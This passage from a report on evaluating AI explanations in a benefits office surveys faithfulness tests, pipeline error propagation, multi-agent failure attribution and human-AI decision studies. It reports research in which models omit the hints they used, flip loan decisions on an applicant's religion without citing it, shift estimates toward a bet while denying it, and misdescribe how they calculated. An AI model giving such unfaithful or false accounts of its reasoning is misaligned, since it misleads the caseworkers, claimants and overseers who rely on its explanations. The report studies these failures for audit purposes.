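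DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes a test that doesn't require altered claims. The assessor collects real claims with the same explanation and calculates the share that got the same output. If the explanation "undeclared wages and a recent move" fits 200 claims and the system flagged only 120 of them, the explanation leaves out something important. The office would have to generate explanations for unflagged claims too, because otherwise the share would always be 100%.

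### Explanations that language models write

The language model only puts the risk model's attribution into prose, so the assessor can check the prose against the attribution to confirm that the facts, their direction and their order are right.

Rating the text cannot replace this comparison. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues had language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Some prompts contained SHAP values, some contained LIME values, and some contained no attribution. Language-model judges rated the three groups almost equally, with averages of 4.28, 4.28 and 4.24 respectively on a five-point scale.

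The comparison is usually impossible if a language model makes the judgement itself, as it would if the office replaced the risk model with a chatbot. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a faithful reasoning trace: each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They argue that a trace is not enough without extra checks, and estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers treated one as enough, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers.

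#### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the hint. Using this test, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations never mentioned the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

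*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were most likely to acknowledge a leaked answer key (79.4%) and least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had given the same answer before (35.5%). By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. This gap matters because a caseworker would normally see only the answer.

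Faithfulness rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. On the same 10,276 cases, one of Young's classifiers gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Decision makers can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness rate advertised by a supplier.

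Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace may omit a hint and be incomplete without being unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. When the models were allowed more computation, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces is useful to a developer trying to fix the problem, but it helps a caseworker much less, because an explanation that leaves out the decisive factor misleads her either way.

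#### Changing one fact in a real case

Hint tests are also becoming less informative, because recent models often ignore the hints. A more realistic test is to change a fact in an ordinary case and see whether the decision changes without the trace citing that fact as a reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this for loan, hiring and university admission decisions, the closest of these experiments to the benefits case. One language model proposed factors that might influence the decision and wrote versions of each application with and without each factor. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a factor as an unmentioned bias if flips in one direction were significantly more common and the reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

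In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved or refused a loan depending on a sentence about the applicant's religion. The finances were identical, but the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The method also found effects that nobody had specified in advance, such as a preference for formal writing.

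Most of these effects are small, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Nobody could detect one by reading a single file. The office could run the same test on a few thousand past claims, for example by changing the claimant's name or district.

A trace can also contain a false denial. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, on a scale where 0 means the bet had no influence and 1 means every estimate fell on the side of the good cause.

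In one case the money went to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million in several steps, while the summary of its trace contained repeated statements that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen often discussed aiming for the good cause in its traces. Betley and colleagues caution that the tasks are partly artificial and don't rank the models fairly, since they developed most of the tasks on Claude. But the example shows why a claim of impartiality in a trace is not evidence that the model was impartial.

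#### Editing the trace

Researchers can also alter the trace itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or removed steps to see whether the model still reached the same answer, which would mean it didn't need the missing steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors instead, to test whether a wrong step leads to a wrong answer.

Barez and colleagues describe models that correct errors in their written reasoning without mentioning them. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then correctly use 13 in the next step. The answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different one. In other cases the written reasoning is coherent, and only examining the model's internals reveals the omission. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits as taught at school. It had in fact combined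 ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size.

#### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. Like Hong and Roth, they measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. They take the similar cases from real datasets, for example two heart patients who differ in at most two recorded features, and so avoid unrealistic inputs. A is the accuracy of the predictions:

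normalised gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If an explanation raised the share of correct predictions from 80% to 86%, that would be 6 of the 20 points available, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, it chose to swerve. The predictors were language models, so the gains don't show how much a caseworker would learn. Even if she learned as much, she couldn't tell which explanations were misleading.

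The assessor can also ask the model to predict its own behavior. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this by having models state which edit to the input would reverse their answer, then making the edit and checking whether the answer changes and whether the edit was as small as possible. This test takes little effort for the benefits office to run, and its result is easy to understand.

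Looking inside the model is not yet a good replacement for these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the effect but almost never connected them.

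The office can't rely on developers' own documents either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such results systematically in its safety framework reports.

### A framework with four criteria

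Lago and colleagues put their four criteria for explanations in medical imaging in order. The first three need only existing data, so doctors spend no time on explanations that fail them. The last column adapts their approach to the benefits office.

| Criterion | For a mammogram heatmap | For the Bellmoor paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Rotate the image or change the radiation dose | Generate 30 paragraphs and vary the rent slightly |
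| Plausibility | Measure the overlap with the known lesion | Compare with the facts an experienced caseworker would cite |
| Fidelity | Remove the highlighted region or randomise the model | Substitute the cited facts or swap the model's points |
| Usefulness | Compare doctors with and without the heatmap | Compare caseworkers with and without the paragraph |

One study compared two kinds of heatmap on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the model to see what each contributes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the model's internal features. Ablation CAM also had higher fidelity, since removing the region it highlighted lowered the model's accuracy, while removing Eigen CAM's region did not.

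The framework sets no pass thresholds, but a developer or regulator can add one for each criterion and justify it for the particular use.

Lago and colleagues test plausibility second and fidelity third, but this order is questionable. In their example, a heatmap shows that a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background of the image. This explanation is faithful but implausible, like the snow in the wolf and husky example. It would fail at the second step, and the doctors might never learn what was wrong with the classifier. The benefits office should test fidelity first. If a faithful explanation then looks absurd to experienced caseworkers, the office should investigate the system instead of looking for a more agreeable explanation.

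### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. Even a developer can do little with the finding that layers 7 and 9 of a model interact. Explanations like these, even when correct, describe the system in terms of things the reader can't check or change.

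The same can happen at the benefits office. "Input 17 added 30 points" perfectly describes the risk model's calculation, but a caseworker can do nothing with it. "Payroll records list wages from Bellmoor Cleaning" describes the same input as a record she can look up. A strict sufficient reason with 251 facts has a different problem, because she could check any one fact but would never get through them all.

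Translating a technical finding into the reader's terms can also make it false. "Input 17" might cover any difference between declared and recorded income, including one caused by a late payslip, so the phrase "wages that the claimant has not declared" may imply wrongdoing that the model did not detect. The assessor therefore has to run the removal and stability tests on the final wording as well as on the attribution behind it. For this claim, the assessor would replace the undeclared wages with a late payslip and check whether the explanation still implies that she hid a job.

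## Tracing a result through a system with several components

The removal and stability tests show whether the Bellmoor paragraph matches what the risk model did. They can't reveal the mistake in the flagged claim, because that mistake happened earlier, when the record matcher joined two women's records. The risk model received the Bellmoor wages as an ordinary number and processed them correctly. To find out why the system flagged this woman, the assessor has to trace the result back through every component that contributed to it.

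### Why accurate explanations don't combine

Suppose each component came with an accurate explanation of its own output. The document reader was 98% confident of the figures on the payslip. The record matcher gave the payroll entry 14 points for similarity, above its cut-off of 12, because the name and date of birth agreed. The risk model added 30 points for undeclared wages. The caseworker wants to know how likely it is that this woman works for Bellmoor Cleaning. None of these numbers measures that, and she can't combine them because they use different units.

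All three explanations are true, but the conclusion is false. The matcher found a similar record, not necessarily the claimant's. The risk model received the wages from that record without the match score of 14, so it treated a doubtful match as certain. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explanation methods designed for single, static models are of limited use when decisions build on one another, because a small early bias can spread to every task that depends on it.

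A system can also fail when every component meets its specification. Suppose another claimant declares her wages by sending in a payslip, but the scan is blurred. The document reader leaves the wage field blank, as its designers intended, since a guess would be worse. The risk model treats a blank as zero, which made sense when claimants typed in the figures. The payroll register shows €400, so the system flags her for undeclared wages. The risk model's attribution would correctly give undeclared wages as the reason for the flag, and a test of the document reader would find it working as intended. The fault is that a blank means "unreadable" in the document reader's output but "zero" in the risk model's input, and neither supplier's explanation covers this mismatch.

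*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study called MAST, which found that poor coordination and poor design do as much harm in systems built from several language models as the errors of individual models. The study examined more than 1,600 records of such systems at work.

### How errors accumulate

If each of four components is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). Nearly one case in five then contains at least one error, even though every supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. For all four to be right at once in 95% of cases, each would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

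The 81% does not measure the accuracy of the flags, because a misread rent figure may leave the score on the same side of the threshold, and a later component may correct an earlier one's error.

Errors in different components are rarely independent. If each of four components is right on 95% of claims, all four could be right on as few as 80% of claims, if no two errors ever fall on the same claim, or as many as 95%, if the errors always coincide. Independent errors would give about 81%, which is close to the worst case for a chain. But overlapping errors do more damage than independent ones where the office relies on one component to catch another's mistakes.

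For example, suppose one claim in ten is hard, perhaps because the claimant's name has several spellings and her documents are poor photocopies. If each component is wrong on 41% of the hard claims and 1% of the others, its overall error rate is still 5%.

| | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| All four components right | 81% | 88% |
| Two particular components both wrong | 0.25% | 1.7% |

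The overall figure improves, but when one component checks another, the check now fails almost seven times as often. All four components are right on 96% of the easy claims and 12% of the hard ones. A caseworker who knows only the average would trust the system far too much with a claimant whose name has several spellings.

Errors are also more common among flagged claims than among claims in general. Suppose the matcher makes a wrong link on 5% of all claims, and the system flags 40% of those claims but only 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 claims, it flags 20 with a wrong link and 95 without one, so 17% of the flagged claims have a wrong link. The supplier's 5% figure is correct for all claims but understates the error rate among flagged ones.

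### Passing credit back through a fixed pipeline

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents a method for attributing a system's final output to its original inputs when the components always run in the same order and pass numbers to one another. The method is meant for cases such as a bank whose loan model uses a credit score produced by another model. An attribution for the bank's model alone would show the contribution of the credit score, but not the contributions of the inputs behind it.

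The method, DeepSHAP, compares the case with a baseline, which is another case that serves as the point of comparison. It starts with the last model and divides the change in its output among that model's direct inputs. If one of those inputs, g, came from an earlier model, the method then divides g's credit among g's own inputs, in proportion to how much each one changed g:

credit of a in f = (credit of a in g) × (credit of g in f) / (change in g)

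Suppose an earlier model computes g = 2a + b, and a final model computes f = 3g + c. In the baseline a, b and c are all 0, and in the case to be explained they are all 1. So g rises from 0 to 3, and f rises from 0 to 10. Of the 10 units of credit for the rise in f, g gets 9 and c gets 1. Since g rose by 3, each unit of that rise gets 9/3 = 3 units of credit.

| Input | Credit in g | Credit per unit of g | Credit in f |
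|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| c | none, since c goes straight into f | | 1 |

The credits of 6, 3 and 1 sum to 10, the whole change in f. Substituting g into the final model gives f = 6a + 3b + c, which confirms the credits.

For nonlinear models, the method only estimates the Shapley values, and the estimate can mislead. Suppose f is instead a flag that goes up when g reaches 2. In the same case, g is 3, so the flag is up, and DeepSHAP gives 2/3 of the credit to a and 1/3 to b. But a raises the flag with or without b, and b can't raise it alone, so the exact Shapley values are 1 for a and 0 for b. The benefits system also ends in a threshold, so the assessor should apply the method to the score of 64 rather than to the flag.

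The method can miss inputs that cancel each other out. If f = 3g and g = a − b, raising both a and b from 0 to 1 leaves g unchanged, though a contributes +3 to f and b contributes −3. The formula would then divide by zero, so the method sets the result to 0 and neither input gets any credit.

#### What the method assumes

The credits depend on the baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men, his sex had no effect and his physical activity mattered much more. Neither result is wrong, but they answer different questions. They recommend averaging the credits over many baseline cases from a relevant group, because a single baseline can bias the result. With an all-black image as the baseline,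 for example, the black parts of a picture got almost no credit even when they seemed important.

The method also assumes a flat causal graph, in which changing one input doesn't change the others. If a claimant moved because she had found a job, the job caused part of the effect that the method attributes to the move. This matters when advising the claimant on what to change, but not when explaining how the model calculated the score.

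Finally, each component has to be a linear model, a tree-based model or a neural network with a numerical output. The risk model probably qualifies, but a matcher that follows hand-written rules and returns "same person" or "different person" doesn't fit easily. The method also can't extend its attributions to the wording of a paragraph.

Where it does apply, the method can also help to find errors that came from upstream. Chen, Lundberg and Lee took a model that predicts mortality from health surveys and recorded people's weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some of the later surveys. Attributions of the model's predictions barely changed, but when the researchers attributed its error instead, weight stood out as a cause of mistakes among people who had died. It didn't stand out among survivors, because the inflated weights happened to push the model's predictions further towards the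 right answer. The benefits office could look for a switch from monthly to four-weekly pay in the same way, provided it had investigated enough claims to know where the model was wrong.

### Naming the agent and the step

Suppose the office replaces the pipeline with a team of agents, which are language models that choose their own actions, use tools and send one another messages. One agent plans the investigation, another searches the registers and another checks the rules. The order of the work now varies from claim to claim, so credit can't be passed back through a fixed formula. Researchers who study such systems instead work on failure attribution, which means finding the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

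*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. A log of where the information came from would lead to the program, even though its output was correct. For each handoff it selects, BLADE therefore checks whether the receiving agent used the information correctly. On four sets of failures, telling the model only which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the handoff checks raised the share of correctly identified steps by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

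The meaning of "decisive" varies between benchmarks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark, Who&When, which defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker. So if the benefits office had an agent for confirming identities, the search agent would be at fault for the Bellmoor link under Who&When's definition, and the identity checker under TraceElephant's.

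#### How accurate the methods are

When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, the best method they tested identified the correct agent 53.5% of the time but the correct step only 14.2% of the time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DoVer* that numbering the steps in the log improved the results substantially, although GPT-5 still identified only about 20% of the steps.

TraceElephant contains 220 failures and gives the investigating model complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent received. Its published tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Who&When with a method that starts from the final result and selects the steps that led to it. They also tested their method on LongRCA, a benchmark whose records average 156 steps.

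*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 12,326 failures. To create them, the researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause is known by construction. BLADE's results cover three of the benchmark's systems.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step | Correct answer to the task supplied? |
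|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% | Yes |
| TraceElephant, complete records | 59.1% | 26.1% | No |
| TraceElephant, complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% | Yes |
| Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% | Yes |
| LongRCA, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% | No |
| Who&When Pro, BLADE on three systems | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% | No |

The high figures on Who&When Pro may mean that inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones. On the natural failures in Who&When, BLADE identified 31.0% of the steps in one subset and 54.0% in the other. The records also differ in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inserting errors. Guo and colleagues also had to remove some fields from the Who&When Pro logs, because a progress ledger revealed the step with the inserted error in 636 of 811 runs of one system.

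The benefits office would be in a harder position because it wouldn't know the correct answer, at least until it had investigated the claim. It should also expect early mistakes to be the hardest to trace. A bad plan, for example, may show no sign of trouble until much later, when a search returns nothing. In TraceElephant, most of the decisive mistakes in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and directs the others, came early. The investigating model identified only 8% of those in the first third of the run, compared with 52% of those in the last third.

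At this level of accuracy, an investigator can use failure attribution to decide where to look first, but it isn't good enough to put in a letter to a claimant as the reason for what happened.

### When experts disagree about the cause

Some of the apparent inaccuracy comes from treating only one answer as correct. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts read 289 records and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts often had different ideas of what the system should have done. In one example, an analyst blamed a step because they expected the agents to start by searching the web. Another analyst thought it was acceptable to start by writing code and did not blame that step.

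These figures overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark any number of steps, and a strict reader will mark more than a lenient one. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose a single agent and step, and they agreed fairly well before discussing the cases. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

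According to In and colleagues, the poor results on earlier benchmarks reflect the benchmarks' design and not a lack of ability in the models. That conclusion goes too far, because BLADE still missed 43% of the steps in one of the three systems on Who&When Pro. The researchers inserted the error in that benchmark themselves and confirmed that it changed the outcome, which leaves much less room for differences of opinion.

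At the benefits office, one investigator might attribute the wrongful flag to the search agent, which linked records by name and date of birth. Another might attribute it to the planning agent, which never requested a payslip. Both are right, since fixing either fault would have prevented the flag. The office shouldn't force them to agree on one cause, and can instead record both, with the repair for each.

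The cause may also lie outside the system. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a coding agent may fail a test because the test itself is faulty, with ambiguous instructions or a broken software environment. Similarly, if an employer entered the wrong date of birth in the payroll register, the result could be wrong even though every agent did its job properly.

### Rerunning the case with the suspected cause changed

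The record of a failure shows what happened before it, but not whether any of those events contributed to it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should rerun the case to support any claim that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The investigator restores the system to its state partway through, changes only the suspected cause, lets the system continue, and compares the result with a rerun in which nothing changed. A less demanding method would also do if it had been validated against such reruns.

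A pattern in finished records can mislead unless it is compared with how common the pattern is across all cases. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service, but so did the attacks in 84.6% of all the tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects the makeup of the collection, and doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, if 85% of the benefits office's wrongful flags involved the record matcher, that would be little evidence against the matcher if 85% of all the office's flags involved it.

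The investigator can change the history by correcting an error, inserting one, or replacing a stretch of the record with neutral text of the same length. She can also keep the words and change only their source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which language models read identical false claims, labelled either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. For the Bellmoor wages, the office could test whether the agents treat "payroll records list wages" differently from "the search agent found a possible match".

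Correcting an agent's history isn't enough if the mistake also led the agent to change something outside it. Suppose an agent acted on the false match by entering a second job in the claimant's file. Deleting the match from the agent's history would leave the entry in the file, where the other agents could still read it. The investigator has to either start the rerun from a point before the agent made the entry or correct both the history and the file.

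#### Whether a restored system is the same system

A rerun is informative only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the system at 24 points, restored each saved state and compared what followed with the live run. The saved files were identical byte for byte. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

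The software decided which tools failed by drawing from a sequence of random numbers, and the saved file didn't record how far along the sequence the live run was. Every restored copy therefore started from the same wrong position. When the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 cases matched the live run. An investigator who only compared restored copies with each other would have found that they agreed and missed the problem.

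The experiment shows that agreement between copies is the wrong thing to check. It doesn't show that imperfect restoration leads to wrong conclusions about real agents, because it used a fixed script in place of a language model and the final grade was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that several research groups already rerun agents from saved or rebuilt states, but that none reports how often the restored system matches the original.

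An exact rerun may be impossible if the system uses a language model that runs on its supplier's computers. The office can instead run the claim many times with and without the Bellmoor link and compare how often it is flagged. If the claim is flagged in 28 of 30 runs with the link and 3 of 30 without it, that is good evidence that the link caused the flag. If the unchanged claim is flagged in only 14 of 30 runs, the original flag was partly due to chance, and the claimant has a reason to object whatever the link contributed.

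In TraceElephant, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps by only 3 percentage points, perhaps because each rerun changed one suspected step and followed only a few more steps. Even with reruns, an investigator has to suspect the right step before she can test it.

### When different suppliers hold the records

The benefits office has to explain the decision, but it may not hold the records it needs to do so. One company might supply the document reader, another the record matcher and a third the language model. Each keeps logs in its own format, for as long as it chooses.

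The outputs that components pass to one another aren't enough to trace a result. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined the 184 cases in Who&When, whose logs record the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them nobody could reliably identify the cause. In their own tests, removing the inputs and the system description from complete records reduced the share of correctly identified steps from 30% to 17%.

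The matcher's output for the Bellmoor link is "same person", whether or not the payroll entry had a tax number. If the entry had no tax number, the matcher had only a name and a date of birth to compare. If it had a tax number that differed from the claimant's, the matcher failed to use evidence that should have ruled out the link. The office would need to fix a different thing in each case.

The office therefore needs a provenance record, which is a log of which component produced what, from which inputs. For this system, it would have to include at least the following:

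| Component | What to record | What the office can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The scan, the extracted text and the confidence | Whether a blank means no wages or an unreadable payslip |
| Record matcher | The details it compared, those that were missing, the score and the cut-off | Whether a tax number conflicted or was absent |
| Risk model | The values it received and its version | Whether it treated a blank as zero |
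| Language model | The full instructions and data it received, and its settings | Whether the paragraph left out a warning or never had one to pass on |

Each entry also needs the claim number and a step number, so that someone can put the logs from different companies in order.

Some suppliers will refuse to share their models. Chen, Lundberg and Lee designed their method partly for this situation. In their credit example, the bank can calculate how much of its decision came from the credit score and send that figure to the credit bureau, which divides it among the facts in its own file. Neither company has to reveal its model, but they have to agree on the same baseline cases and trust each other's arithmetic. The bank can check that the bureau's figures add up to the total it sent, but not that the bureau divided the total among the right facts. An outside assessor with access to both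 models could catch that error.

The office has the most influence over its suppliers before it signs a contract. It can require each of them to keep these records, make them available when a claimant contests a decision, and allow reruns on the version of the software that handled the claim. The AI Act generally requires deployers to keep logs for six months, which may be too short, since CK was still in court years after a phone company refused her a contract. A supplier that replaces its language model every few months may also be unable to offer the old version years later, which would leave only the stored inputs and outputs.

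If the matcher's supplier has already deleted its records, rerunning the risk model cannot replace them. The office would then have to confirm the job with the claimant or with Bellmoor Cleaning before relying on the link to stop her payment.

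## Which explanations have improved decisions in experiments

The caseworker may decide no better with the Bellmoor paragraph than without it, even if the assessor confirms that the paragraph is true and every supplier has kept its records. In experiments, explanations have improved decisions only slightly on average. The forms that help more are mainly those that give people something to check.

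### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of people making decisions with right and wrong answers. To compare studies with different tasks, Haag divided each difference in average accuracy by the spread of participants' scores, which gives a result in standard deviations.

People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this support outperforms about 70% of people without it. Most of the benefit came from the prediction. People who also got an explanation did only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who saw just the prediction. The average person with an explanation therefore outperforms about 54% of those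 who saw just the prediction, where 50% would mean no effect.

Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment of people to groups or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. In studies with a high risk of bias, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. In those with a low risk, they added 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

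Haag also compared three kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Gain over the prediction alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar past cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between the three kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The three kinds may still differ in how well they work, because the interval for counterfactuals includes both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the kind of explanation, but the meta-analysis couldn't test that.

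These averages also treat all errors alike. If an explanation prevented five wrongful stops but caused five extra overpayments, accuracy would stay the same. The benefits office's loss would fall by 10 units, however, because it counts a wrongful stop as three times as bad as an overpayment. An explanation with almost no effect on accuracy could therefore still be useful or harmful.

### Synergy and feedback

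A stricter standard than Haag's is synergy, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone:

synergy = performance together − the better of (person alone, AI alone)

Suppose a caseworker alone is right on 65% of claims, the risk model on 80%, and the caseworker with the model's help on 75%. The model has improved her decisions by 10 points, but the synergy is −5 points because the office would make fewer errors by always following the model.

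Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that human–AI synergy was negative on average across 74 studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* because they suspected that participants had had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study consisted of one session of 30 cases with no practice, and participants were not told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this outcome feedback.

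Synergy was clearly negative when people got explanations without feedback, at −0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it was 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

Explanations and feedback might work well together because feedback can show people which explanations to distrust. For example, a caseworker who learns how each claim turned out may notice, after a few dozen claims, that flags based only on a payroll match are often wrong. Without feedback, she could read the same explanations for years and not find this out.

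However, the result is correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy where people were better than the AI on their own. If researchers gave feedback more often in such tasks, feedback would seem to help even if it had no effect. Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the effects stayed in the same direction. That makes this kind of explanation less likely, but the studies may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

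Caseworkers in a benefits office get little feedback on their decisions. A caseworker may learn months later that a tribunal reversed her decision to stop a payment, and she may never learn which of the payments she continued were wrong. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. The office could let new caseworkers practise on old claims it has already investigated thoroughly, and show them the outcome after each one.

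### Written rationales

Feedback does not guarantee better decisions, as an experiment with written rationales shows. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Participants saw the facts of each case and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter got no rationale for the prediction. The others got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it. Everyone learned the right answer after each of the 20 cases.

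The rationales didn't detectably change accuracy, but people who read neutral rationales followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive rationales had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. An office therefore can't prevent over-reliance just by asking its language model for a neutral tone.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in agreement with the model was on wrong predictions. The model was right more often than wrong, so the increase should have raised accuracy if it had been spread equally across right and wrong predictions. People who saw no rationale were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

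This result fits poorly with the hopeful reading of Berger and colleagues' reanalysis. Twenty cases may be too few to learn from, or the rationales for right and wrong predictions may have been so alike that there was nothing to learn.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues compared several prose explanations of AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Each of four other groups of 25 also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, arguments for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

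| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

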